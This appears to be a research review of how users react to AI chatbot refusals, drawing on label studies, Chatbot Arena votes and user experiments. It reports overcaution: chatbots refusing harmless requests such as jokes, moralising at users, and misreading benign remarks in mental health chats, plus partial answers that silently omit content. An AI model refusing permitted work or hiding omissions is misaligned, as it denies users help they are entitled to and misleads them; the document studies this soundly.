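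The closest chatbot equivalent to a trigger warning is a line such as "this answer discusses overdose" before a complete answer. Judging by these studies, such a line probably wouldn't calm readers or drive many of them away. The studies have little bearing on refusals, because everyone who sees a trigger warning can still read on.

### Fact-check labels

MIT IDE's research brief *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) explains that professional fact-checkers find false or misleading posts on social media and attach warnings to them. These warnings seem especially likely to backfire, because many people think fact-checkers are biased. They might take a "false" label as proof that a story is true and that someone wants to suppress it.

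Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, used data from 21 experiments with 14,133 participants to test whether warning labels backfire. Participants judged true and false news posts, either with no labels or with labels on most of the false ones. Labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, according to *Fact-checking works* (2024) by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were smaller, at 12.9% and 16.7%. A short summary of the research, *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024), adds that labels didn't backfire even among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers.

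Participants in these experiments knew that researchers were watching and had nothing to gain by sharing anything. Figures from real platforms are consistent with the experimental results but harder to interpret. Maldita.es reports that at least 53% of Facebook and Instagram users in Europe who were about to share a post decided not to when a fact-check warning appeared. The figure has no comparison group, so it may include people who would have changed their minds at any pop-up.

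A more serious problem is that readers who see warnings on some stories may assume the others have been checked and found accurate, when fact-checkers can't check everything. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in a 2020 paper. In one of their experiments, people who saw no labels would have considered sharing about 30% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines had labels, people would have considered sharing 16% of the labelled ones and 36% of the unlabelled ones.

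With these figures, labels would reduce the sharing of false headlines overall only if fact-checkers labelled more than about 30% of them. The real threshold is probably lower, since readers who rarely see a label have less reason to infer anything from its absence. Martel and Rand's experiments can't show whether it is, because so many of the false posts in them had labels. Pennycook and colleagues found that also marking some true headlines as true stopped the unlabelled false headlines from gaining credibility, presumably because a missing label then meant only that nobody had checked.

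The implied truth effect is a real case of warning labels backfiring, but it isn't reactance, because it doesn't depend on readers feeling angry or restricted. When only some false claims are labelled, readers sensibly infer that the unlabelled ones are more likely to be true, and a politer label wouldn't stop them.

### Corrections and the backfire effect

Fact-checkers can also publish a correction, which explains what is wrong with a claim. The backfire effect is the idea that a correction makes people believe the claim more strongly. It became famous after a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler.

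In Nyhan and Reifler's best-known experiment, 130 students read a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 American invasion. Some of them also read that an official US report had found no such stockpiles. Conservative students who read this correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who didn't read it. That comparison makes the result a boomerang in the strict sense, but the result depended on the conservatives in an already small sample. In a second experiment with a differently worded article, the correction didn't backfire among conservatives in general, although it still seemed to among those who considered Iraq the country's most important problem.

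In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for more cases of backfire. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, testing corrections on 52 issues chosen because they were likely to divide people along party lines. No correction made people's beliefs less accurate overall, or reliably did so among the people expected to resist it most. On average, people's beliefs became more accurate, even when the facts embarrassed a politician they supported.

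Nyhan and Reifler then studied fact-checks of Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign claims with Porter and Wood. The fact-checks made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but didn't change how they felt about him. Whether the corrections worked depends on whether the goal was to correct factual beliefs or change votes, but the results give no reason to say they backfired by either standard.

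These results are encouraging for chatbots that correct users, but they don't transfer easily to chatbots that refuse to answer, because a correction gives people information. A Trump supporter may dislike a fact-check but can still consider the crime statistic in it. Fact-check labels also tell a distrustful reader that somebody has looked into the story and found it false. A refusal such as "I can't discuss that" gives an annoyed user nothing to reconsider later.

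### Labels on AI-generated content

Social media companies now also label images, videos and text made with AI. These labels identify where something came from, but Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that readers also treat them as a sign of whether it is true. Americans and Britons rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. The AI label makes people more careful with both false and true stories, so whether this is a failure depends on what the label is for.

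Labeling persuasive writing as AI-generated may not change how persuasive it is. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Most of those who were told that an AI had written it believed this, but the argument persuaded them about as much as it persuaded everyone else.

In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether vague labels put people off. They showed 371 people in China short videos about AI with no label, the label "Content generated by AI", or the label "Suspected AI, please verify". Participants then rated how much they intended to avoid similar content on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.37 with no label, 3.67 with the clear label and 4.05 with the vague one. The average with the vague label was a little over half a standard deviation higher than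 with no label (d = 0.57). The clear label's effect was smaller and not statistically significant. A second experiment with 389 people, in a setting that resembled TikTok, also found more avoidance with vague labels.

Gong and colleagues attribute this to the discomfort of seeing something that looks real while a label suggests that it may not be. They didn't mention freedom or control in their questions about discomfort, so reactance probably isn't the right name for it. Scrolling past a doubtful video may even be sensible, since a viewer told to "please verify" it has no easy way to do so. The experiments also measured only what people said they would avoid, and nobody had to give up a video they wanted to watch. Still, the result suggests that a vague notice can put people off even when it isn't bossy. "I may not be able to help with some medical topics" has a similar flaw, because the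 user can't tell whether it applies to her question.

### What changes when the answer is missing

People remain free to smoke, watch, read or share whatever carries one of these labels. In Brehm's terms, a label can at most threaten a freedom. A refusal removes one, at least with that chatbot, so it might provoke stronger reactance than any label in these studies. Of the findings on labels, annoyance probably carries over best to refusals, since even labels that take nothing away can provoke it.

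When a text warning on a cigar pack fails, the smoker smokes as much as she would have without it, and only the cost of printing it is lost. But someone who is refused an answer may find a worse one elsewhere, so a refusal can do harm without changing what she wants. A label usually can't, so the rarity of boomerang effects in the label studies is less reassuring about refusals than it looks.

The implied truth effect might also apply to refusals. Suppose a chatbot refuses several questions about medicines and then answers one about mixing cold remedies. The user might reasonably conclude that the company has checked the topics it allows, and trust the answer more than she should. Researchers could test this by showing people the same wrong answer after either a few refusals or a few ordinary replies, and asking how confident they are in it. If refusals made the wrong answer more convincing,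 a developer who measured only anger would miss the problem, because the people at risk would be those who weren't angered by the refusals.

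## How do people rate an AI that refuses?

People rate refusals far below answers, whether they compare two replies or score one on its own. They dislike curt refusals most and vague half-answers least. But in the one experiment that also measured people's opinions of the system as a whole, a handful of refusals barely changed those opinions.

### How strongly do people prefer an answer?

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared brief refusals that gave no reason with three other types, labelled factual, diverting (steering the user towards something else) and opinionated. One study covered refusals based on inability, and another covered refusals based on policy. Participants found the brief refusals more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting ones. The studies compared refusals only with each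 other, so they don't show how much people would have preferred an answer.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used votes from Chatbot Arena to study how people rate refusals. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see replies from two AI models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch kept the 49,938 match-ups in which the user had sent a single prompt, labelled 3,500 replies by hand, and trained a small language model to label the rest. Pasch counted refusals that gave both an ethical and a technical reason as policy refusals.

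| Reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a caveat about the system's limits | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Inability refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Policy refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Policy refusals won 8% of their match-ups, tied 41% and lost 51%. Because many match-ups ended in ties, even ordinary answers won only 36%. Excluding ties, ordinary answers won 52%, inability refusals 26% and policy refusals 14%.

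Some of the ties probably occurred because both models refused, leaving the user little to choose between. Refusals did even worse against ordinary answers, with policy refusals winning 4% of match-ups and inability refusals 13%. Voters evidently minded ethical caveats much less than refusals, since answers with a caveat won 27% of match-ups against ordinary answers. In one of Pasch's examples, a disclaimer about not encouraging gambling comes before the betting formulas that the user wanted.

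These votes show which reply people preferred but not how strongly. The website also shows refusals at their worst, because users see them beside the answer they could have had. The person with the headache sees only "I can't answer that" and has to imagine what she is missing. On the other hand, Pasch's labelling program was right only 88% of the time in testing. It probably labelled some ordinary answers as refusals, which would make refusals look more popular than they are.

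Policy refusals did worse than inability refusals even after Pasch adjusted for the models involved, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the prompt. Compared with an ordinary answer, a policy refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and an inability refusal by 21. Pasch suggests that policy refusals may seem patronising or moralising. That would fit with reactance, but the votes don't record what people felt.

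The two kinds of refusal also respond to different questions. If someone asks for the current price of gold, and one model says it has no live data while the other makes up a figure, a sensible user might well vote for the refusal. She has much less reason to do so if she asks for a rude joke and one model refuses while the other tells one. Pasch didn't adjust for the question, so part of the gap may come from what people asked rather than the reason they were given.

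The models are also old by now. Pasch doesn't name them or say when people voted, but the paper came out in 2025, and its examples include the phrase "As an AI language model". Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models have since largely stopped apologising when they refuse. People might vote against a modern refusal less often, although they would still be comparing it with an answer.

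### Which refusals do people mind least?

Pasch also found that policy refusals won 9 percentage points more often when they were one standard deviation longer, and 1.6 points more often when they were one standard deviation closer in content to the prompt. If the prompt were about painkillers, a refusal that mentioned them would score higher on closeness than "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Inability refusals won 2.5 points more often with the same increase in closeness, but their length made no significant difference.

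Pasch recommends that refusals include reasons and alternatives, which would make them longer. But across all replies in the dataset, longer ones did about 8 points better, so voters may simply like long replies. Length is also a crude measure of explanation, since a long refusal may give reasons, suggest something useful or just repeat a warning.

Zheng and colleagues separated these possibilities by testing the five kinds of reply from direct refusal to full answer. They recruited 480 Americans, who each asked four chatbots two questions apiece, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. Participants chose topics from a list and saw replies that GPT-4o had written in advance. They rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several scales. The regression results imply these averages:

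| Kind of reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would use again | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

People disliked partial compliance less than any other kind of refusal. It lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points compared with a full answer, while a direct refusal lowered it by 3.5 points and added more than twice as much frustration.

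Explaining a refusal improved satisfaction by about three quarters of a point over a direct refusal. Redirection did about as well as explanation on most measures but seemed less transparent. Wester and colleagues had found that people generally liked diverting refusals, but redirection had no particular advantage in this experiment. Its appeal may depend on what the chatbot offers instead.

Participants rated partial compliance about as transparent as an explained refusal, even though the partial replies never mentioned that anything was missing. Many participants may not have noticed the omission, so the high ratings are a weak reason to prefer partial compliance if honesty matters.

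The questions also suited partial compliance. They included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", for which a general reply can be fairly useful. Partial compliance would probably lose some of its lead on questions where people need details, like the painkiller one, particularly if they had to act on the reply before rating it.

### Does it matter why someone asks?

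Zheng and colleagues wrote an innocent motive and a bad one for each question. For example, participants asking how to start a fire without matches read either that they were preparing for a camping trip or that they might need to destroy evidence of a crime. Half the participants got full answers when their motive was innocent and refusals when it was bad. The other half got the reverse.

The motive made little difference compared with the kind of reply. Combining the regression results gives these approximate satisfaction ratings:

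| Kind of reply | Innocent motive | Bad motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

People preferred a full answer even when their supposed motive was bad. They also rated full answers to badly motivated requests as more ethically appropriate than direct refusals (about 5.8 versus about 4.1). Zheng and colleagues call this pattern concerning.

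They also conclude that people with bad motives reacted more negatively to refusals, but their figures show the opposite for direct and explained refusals. They based this conclusion on the regression terms that combine a bad motive with a refusal. Those terms overlap with a separate term for whether the chatbot had refused the wrong requests, so they mean little on their own. Adding up all the terms gives the ratings in the table, where people with innocent motives were about 0.7 points less satisfied with a direct refusal than people with bad motives. This is what one would expect, since they had done nothing to deserve a refusal.

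The preference for full answers is less alarming because the questions were mild. One participant's bad motive was to write a misleading advert for a fad diet, but the question was about the benefits of a balanced diet. A full answer would hardly help with the advert, and anyone could easily find the same information elsewhere. The experiment can't show whether people would approve of a full answer to a dangerous request.

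The participants were also only pretending to have these motives. Someone playing a criminal may report being satisfied with the answer because a criminal would be, or may forget the role and give their own rating. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether participants stayed in character.

Pasch could see Chatbot Arena users' prompts but not their reasons for asking. He ran the prompts that led to policy refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and requests for help with illegal activities. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of match-ups and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Refusals won most often on prompts flagged for hate (17%) or illegal activity (15%) and least often on prompts flagged for sexual or violent content (5% each), though the hate category had only 41 prompts and the sexual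 category only 42.

Pasch concludes that people accept refusals more readily when a request is clearly harmful. That is plausible, but the other model was probably also more likely to refuse those requests. A refusal is more likely to win against another refusal than against an answer, so its win rate could rise even if people were no more tolerant of refusals. Ties were also more common for flagged prompts, reaching 51% for illegal activity, as we would expect if both models often refused.

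In the same data, 70% of policy refusals were responses to prompts the tool hadn't flagged, such as light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful requests, so these weren't all over-refusals. But if even half were, developers could remove a large share of the least popular refusals without changing how the model handles dangerous requests.

### What do reward models prefer?

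During training, developers often use a reward model, a separate model that scores candidate replies, in place of human raters. Zheng and colleagues tested whether these scores matched their participants' ratings. They gave five publicly available reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, the same question with no motive, an innocent motive or a bad one.

Reward models often scored partial compliance lowest among the refusals, although participants had liked it best. Several gave their highest scores to direct refusals when the motive was bad. Motive also affected the models' scores much more than it had affected people's ratings. For the mild questions, most reward models gave higher scores to full answers and partial compliance when the motive was innocent, but to direct and explained refusals when it was bad.

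The reward models' rankings differed when requests were more obviously risky. Zheng and colleagues tested the models on 440 requests, taken from another dataset, that looked harmful but could be harmless in context. Two of the models ranked full answers first whatever the user's motive, while others ranked them lower. Developers who trained similar chatbots with different reward models could therefore end up with chatbots that refuse quite differently.

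Zheng and colleagues think these scores partly explain why partial compliance is rare in practice. They tested nine language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that partial compliance was the least common kind of refusal when the user's motive was bad. However, commercial chatbot companies may use reward models that are very different from the public ones in this experiment.

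The mismatch isn't necessarily a fault in the reward models. Participants rated how satisfied they were, whereas a reward model may also have to penalise help with fraud. A vague reply might also deserve a low score, because it doesn't properly help an innocent user or tell her that she needs to look elsewhere. Copying participants' ratings would fix the mismatch but also teach the chatbot to give full answers to users with bad motives.

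### Would people rather have a wrong answer?

Refusing can prevent a false answer as well as a harmful one. Nahar and colleagues compared refusals with true and false answers in an experiment with 599 Americans in February 2026. Each participant saw 18 questions, such as "What happens if you swallow gum?" and "How can I sober up quickly if I drink too much?" GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the replies beforehand, but an animation made them appear to be typed live.

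One group got nine true answers and nine false ones. In the other four groups, refusals replaced two or four of those answers, half of them true and half false. All the refusals were inability refusals. Some groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", and others also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

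| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| 2 refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2 refusals with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 refusals with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

People were much more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. On average, they rated the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and that of false answers at about 3.1. Since 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, they had some doubts about the false answers but did not know they were false.

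That preference makes some sense, because a doubtful answer about chewing gum does no harm and the user can check it. But a false answer about codeine and wine could kill her. Nobody in the experiment had to act on an answer or face the consequences of a wrong one, so the ratings don't reflect the main reason for refusing.

In principle, participants were quite sympathetic to inability refusals. At the end, they rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 4.1 that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, and 3.7 that it is reassuring when an AI system admits its limits instead of guessing. They were split on whether they would rather have some answer than none, with an average of 3.0. But people who approve of a policy can still be annoyed when it applies to their own question. The same participants had given unexplained refusals an average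 rating just above 1, the lowest possible score.

Giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when there were two refusals. With four refusals, it raised satisfaction by only 0.18 points, which could have been due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can soften an occasional refusal but can't make up for frequent ones.

Repetition could also account for this. The chatbot gave only two stock reasons, so participants who got two refusals saw each reason once, while those who got four saw each twice. A reason may sound less sincere the second time, particularly when the chatbot says it couldn't find enough information about something as ordinary as swallowing gum. A chatbot that gave a specific, believable reason each time might keep more of the benefit.

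When the AI gave no reason for refusing, four refusals lowered satisfaction no more than two did. Two had already brought it down to 1.23 on a scale that starts at 1, so four could hardly have lowered it further.

### Why does the overall rating barely change?

After the 18 questions, Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and to say whether they intended to use it again. On a five-point scale, the average of these ratings was only 0.09 points higher for the system that never refused than for the ones that did. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.10 points lower to 0.28 points higher, so refusing may lower ratings slightly but is unlikely to lower them by much.

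Part of the reason is that most replies weren't refusals, and people judged the system on all of them. Participants who got no refusals gave their 18 replies an average satisfaction of 3.38, while those who got two explained refusals gave theirs 3.21. Replacing two average replies with two explained refusals, and leaving every other rating unchanged, would produce almost exactly that drop. People disliked the refusals but didn't rate the other replies lower because of them.

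The satisfaction ratings may also overstate how much people minded. Participants had to rate their satisfaction with "the AI's answer" when the AI had given none, so a low score was almost the only sensible response. It needn't mean that they were angry or had lost faith in the system. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people considered a system that withheld uncertain predictions just as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a prediction.

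The system in this experiment also had a bigger problem than refusing, because half of its answers were false and people partly noticed. A few refusals might stand out more in a chatbot that is nearly always right. But they might also be easier to forgive, since Nahar and colleagues cite evidence that people tolerate errors better after a run of successes.

Refusals didn't make people trust the remaining answers more, either. On average, people rated the accuracy of true answers at 3.98 in the group without refusals and between 3.86 and 3.92 in the other groups. Ratings of false answers were also similar across groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues infer that users don't automatically see caution as a sign of discernment.

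However, participants had no reason to trust the remaining answers more, because the refusals had replaced equal numbers of true and false answers, leaving half of the rest false. A system that refused only when it would have been wrong would become more reliable with each refusal, and people might learn to notice. The result is somewhat reassuring about the implied truth effect, because inability refusals didn't make false answers more convincing in this study. But because the questions were in random order, Nahar and colleagues couldn't test whether a refusal changed how people rated the next answer.

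The ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected seem to contradict this stable view of the system. Willingness to use a chatbot again was 2.5 out of 7 after a direct refusal and 5.5 after a full answer. But participants saw only two replies from each chatbot, so a refusal made up at least half of what they knew about it. People in the other experiment gave their opinion after 18 replies, at most four of which were refusals. A first-time user who is refused may react like Zheng's participants, while a regular user has many earlier replies to judge the system by.

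Policy refusals might also do more damage than inability refusals, because they can imply that the person was wrong to ask. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study of mental health support in which Tang and colleagues found that a refusal can affect the user's relationship with the chatbot beyond that one exchange. Someone who has been confiding in a chatbot for weeks could take a policy refusal much harder than a new user would. An experiment like Nahar and colleagues' but with policy refusals would help settle this.

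How often people get refusals matters too. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, refusals made up 11% or 22% of replies in the groups that received them, compared with about 6% in Pasch's data. The average user's opinion of a chatbot may therefore suffer even less than it did in the experiment. But refusals aren't spread evenly, and someone who mostly asks about medicines could get far more of them than someone who mostly asks for recipes.

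Some people do give a system that refuses a lower overall rating. Nahar and colleagues measured need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity, by asking participants how well statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" described them. People one standard deviation above the average rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. Those one standard deviation below the average rated it 0.24 points lower, although that difference could have been due to chance. The overall difference may therefore be small because opposite reactions partly cancel out.

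People with a high need for closure found individual refusals no less satisfying than other people did, but they were somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. If a developer made a chatbot guess more often to please the users who most dislike a refusing system, those users would be the least likely to notice its wrong guesses.

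Even a stable rating doesn't show that people would keep using the system. Participants were paid to finish all 18 questions, and they couldn't rephrase a question, argue with the chatbot or open another one. Outside the study, a user might still think well of a chatbot after a refusal but go elsewhere for that one answer.

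## Is the reaction to a refusal reactance or disappointment?

The reaction is probably mostly disappointment. People strongly dislike refusals even when the chatbot forbids nothing, and some of the remaining dislike seems to come from feeling judged. Reactance may well add to it, but no published experiment appears to have measured reactance, or perceived threat to freedom, after an AI refusal.

### Four explanations

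When a chatbot won't tell someone with a headache whether to take a painkiller, she could be upset because she still doesn't know what to do (lost help) or because she expected an answer (violated expectation). She might also feel that the reply accuses her of something (feeling judged), or she might resent the chatbot for deciding what she may know (threatened freedom), which is the only one of the four that leads to reactance.

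Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people one of four messages in place of the answer:

- an error page
- "I don't have enough information to answer that."
- "My rules don't let me answer questions about medicines."
- "That's an irresponsible thing to ask, so I won't answer."

All four leave her equally uninformed, but each explanation predicts a different pattern of annoyance.

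| Explanation | Most annoying message |
|---|---|
| Lost help | All four equally |
| Violated expectation | Whichever she least expected |
| Feeling judged | The accusation |
| Threatened freedom | The rule and the accusation |

If people expected every message equally, a policy refusal could be worse than an inability refusal only because they felt judged or felt their freedom was threatened. Each problem also has a different remedy. Giving the phone number of an open pharmacy would make up for much of the lost help, and advance notice would correct the expectation. Neutral wording would remove the accusation but leave the rule in place.

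People's behavior after a refusal is less useful for telling reactance from disappointment. Someone who feels reactance may rephrase the question to get around the rule, but so may someone who is merely disappointed and still needs an answer.

Policy refusals did worse than inability refusals in the Chatbot Arena votes, but the votes can't show whether this was because users felt judged or because they felt their freedom was threatened.

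### How much does disappointment explain?

The refusals in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were all inability refusals, so they didn't forbid anything or criticise anyone. People still rated their satisfaction with the unexplained ones at about 1.2 out of 5 on average. A policy refusal could hardly score much lower, so very low ratings aren't evidence of reactance.

After the 18 questions, participants also rated six negative statements about refusals in general, such as "I find it frustrating when AI systems refuse to answer". Their agreement averaged 3.12 out of 5, close to the middle of the scale. Among the groups that received refusals, those given reasons were less negative.

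Not getting help can't explain why it made a difference when the AI gave reasons for refusing. A user told that the AI found conflicting information about swallowing gum still doesn't know what happens if she swallows it. Nahar and colleagues tested whether reasons worked because they made the AI seem more confident in its refusals, and found no reliable evidence for this. Perhaps a reason makes a refusal less surprising, or suggests that the system at least tried.

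In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, how well a reply matched participants' expectations explained more of the variation in every rating than any other factor. However, participants judged this match after reading the reply, in the same survey as their satisfaction, and someone who liked an answer would probably also say that she expected it. Their expectations were also about what the model should have done, which can be quite different from what they thought it would do. A better test would be to tell half the participants beforehand that the chatbot doesn't answer medical questions.

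The same survey's frustration question doesn't separate these explanations, because it covered feeling "blocked, disappointed, or annoyed". Feeling blocked suggests reactance and feeling disappointed suggests the user minded not getting help, but both would produce the same score.

### When a chatbot tells people what to do

The closest experiment tested advice instead of refusals. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) had 158 people in the United States talk to a chatbot while imagining two situations. In one, participants imagined that they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but now wanted a large fast-food meal. The chatbot tried to change their minds in one of three styles.

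The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." The polite one said that it respected the choice and asked whether the person had considered a salad. The third used "verbal leakage", meaning that it pretended to let its real opinion slip before correcting itself. For example, it would start to say that the person was skipping the healthy options for something "less nutritious", apologise, and suggest a veggie wrap. Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales:

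| Style | Threat to freedom | Anger | Guilt | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 2.00 | 1.73 | 2.10 | 3.44 |
| Direct | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.29 | 2.62 |
| Verbal leakage | 2.83 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 3.00 |

The difference in perceived threat between the polite and verbal leakage styles is large compared with how much individuals varied (d = 0.90). But every average for threat and anger is well below 4, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant disagreed that the chatbot had threatened her freedom, even when it was bossy. Each person also rated two conversations, and the analysis seems to treat the two ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A difference this large would probably remain in a stricter analysis.

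Verbal leakage felt as threatening as a direct order, which is odd because it ended with a mild suggestion. One reason may be that participants rated threat by saying whether the message tried to manipulate or pressure them, and a fake slip of the tongue is rather manipulative. Verbal leakage also made people feel guiltier than politeness did, whereas the direct style didn't clearly do so, so participants may have been reacting partly to the chatbot's disapproval. If so, even the standard questions about threat to freedom don't fully separate reactance from feeling judged.

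These chatbots gave unwanted advice but didn't withhold anything, and participants could still order the pizza. The experiment suggests that a bossy refusal would provoke more reactance than a polite one. It can't show whether a polite refusal would provoke any, because that depends on how people react to being denied an answer.

### Which refusals accuse or moralise?

According to politeness theory in linguistics, people in a conversation want others to think well of them (positive face) and want to act without interference (negative face). A refusal can threaten both, and the two threats correspond closely to feeling judged and losing a freedom.

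In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language chatbots use to refuse requests they treat as unsafe. The refusals opened with an apology but tended to become moralising, telling users what is "important" and what is "not appropriate".

Li and colleagues divide this kind of language into more specific types. In reply to the painkiller question, they might look like this:

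- **Negative stance**, which presents the request as wrong: "Mixing pills and alcohol is irresponsible, so I won't help."
- **Normative suggestion**, which offers an alternative as the better thing to do: "A more responsible choice would be to think about how much you drink."
- **Statement of principle**, a general moral remark that ignores the person's situation: "Health should always come first."

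Criticism was common in the collected refusals. It was rarest in replies about suicide and self-harm, where about 40% of refusals still took a negative stance. Softening was much less common. None of the refusals contained a hedge, and only 3% gave an explanation before saying no, though 55% offered to help with something else.

A sympathetic refusal can also imply an accusation. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined and recommended a mental health professional for anyone having thoughts about harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such concern still implies something is wrong with the user. That implication may be reasonable after a question about stabbing, but "If you're struggling with alcohol, help is available" could insult someone who has had two glasses of wine at a wedding.

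How much criticism people get probably depends on which chatbot they use. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. These replies were to harmful requests, so they may overstate how often chatbots criticise people who ask ordinary questions. The labels are also imperfect. GPT-5.5, which applied them, agreed with human coders fairly well on negative stance but less well on normative suggestion. When Claude Opus 4.8 applied the same labels, it found only 6 of the 20 normative suggestions the human coders had identified.

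Li and colleagues studied how refusals were worded, not how users responded, so the idea that moralising language makes people feel judged remains a plausible guess. But in Chatbot Arena, answers with an ethical caveat won about as often as ordinary answers, so people may not mind a little moralising as long as they get what they asked for. Moralising may bother them more when it comes with a refusal.

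### Refusals during mental health support

People who use chatbots for emotional support describe all four reactions. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 such users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed 6 users and 10 professionals. It divides the experience of a refusal into five stages, beginning before the refusal.

| Stage | Harms | Benefits |
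|---|---|---|
| Forming expectations | A user who saw the chatbot as a friend was angry when it refused, and one who saw it as a tool still felt somewhat betrayed | One user said that information about the system's limits would itself feel like care |
| Triggering the refusal | The system mistook harmless remarks for risky ones, which felt insulting | A professional could see why a chatbot would decline to say where to find methamphetamine |
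| Wording | Users felt shame, or as if they were losing a friend | An open refusal at least makes clear what has happened |
| Referral | "See a doctor" felt patronising, and crisis lines raised fears about privacy | One user later agreed that he had needed professional help |
| Aftermath | One user still felt that nobody could help | Another decided that the chatbot had stopped him because he was getting too worked up |

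One man was chatting with a chatbot about ageing and mentioned that a single drink now made him tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He hadn't asked for medical advice, so he hadn't lost much help. He was bothered instead that the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side, and he began to worry about what might happen to the things he had told it.

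Wording affected how much users blamed themselves. One woman felt ashamed when a chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate. She preferred a message from Replika, a companion app, saying that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". Both messages withhold the same help, so her preference supports the explanation that users react badly to refusals because they feel judged. She also disliked gentle changes of subject, because they made it harder to tell that the chatbot had refused.

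The clearest example of reactance came from a user who thought of ChatGPT as a friend. "You're not supposed to limit our conversation," he said of a refusal that had angered him. That sounds like a reaction to a threatened freedom, although he also strongly expected a friend to talk about anything. He later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and wished he had listened sooner. His anger evidently didn't stop him from eventually accepting the advice, but living ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre may have made it easier to follow.

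With only six users, the interviews can show that these reactions exist but not how common they are. In the survey, participants read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The results were less dramatic than the interviews, with average ratings close to neutral for both users (3.64) and professionals (4.07). Participants also expected the long-term impact to be better than the short-term impact (4.07 versus 3.49). The descriptions came from news stories and Reddit posts, which were mostly negative, so typical refusals might have scored higher. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves while seeking support.

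### The #Keep4o protest

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company brought the old model back within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The removal of GPT-4o was more like the Miami detergent ban than a refusal, because users lost a familiar product and got a substitute they hadn't chosen. The conditions also favored reactance, since Brehm thought people had to know about a freedom before they could miss it, and these users had been choosing GPT-4o for months.

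In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from the first nine days. About 27% described an attachment to the model, and 13% described reliance on it for work or other tasks. Lai then searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice and for two kinds of protest, one about users' rights and the other about grief or betrayal.

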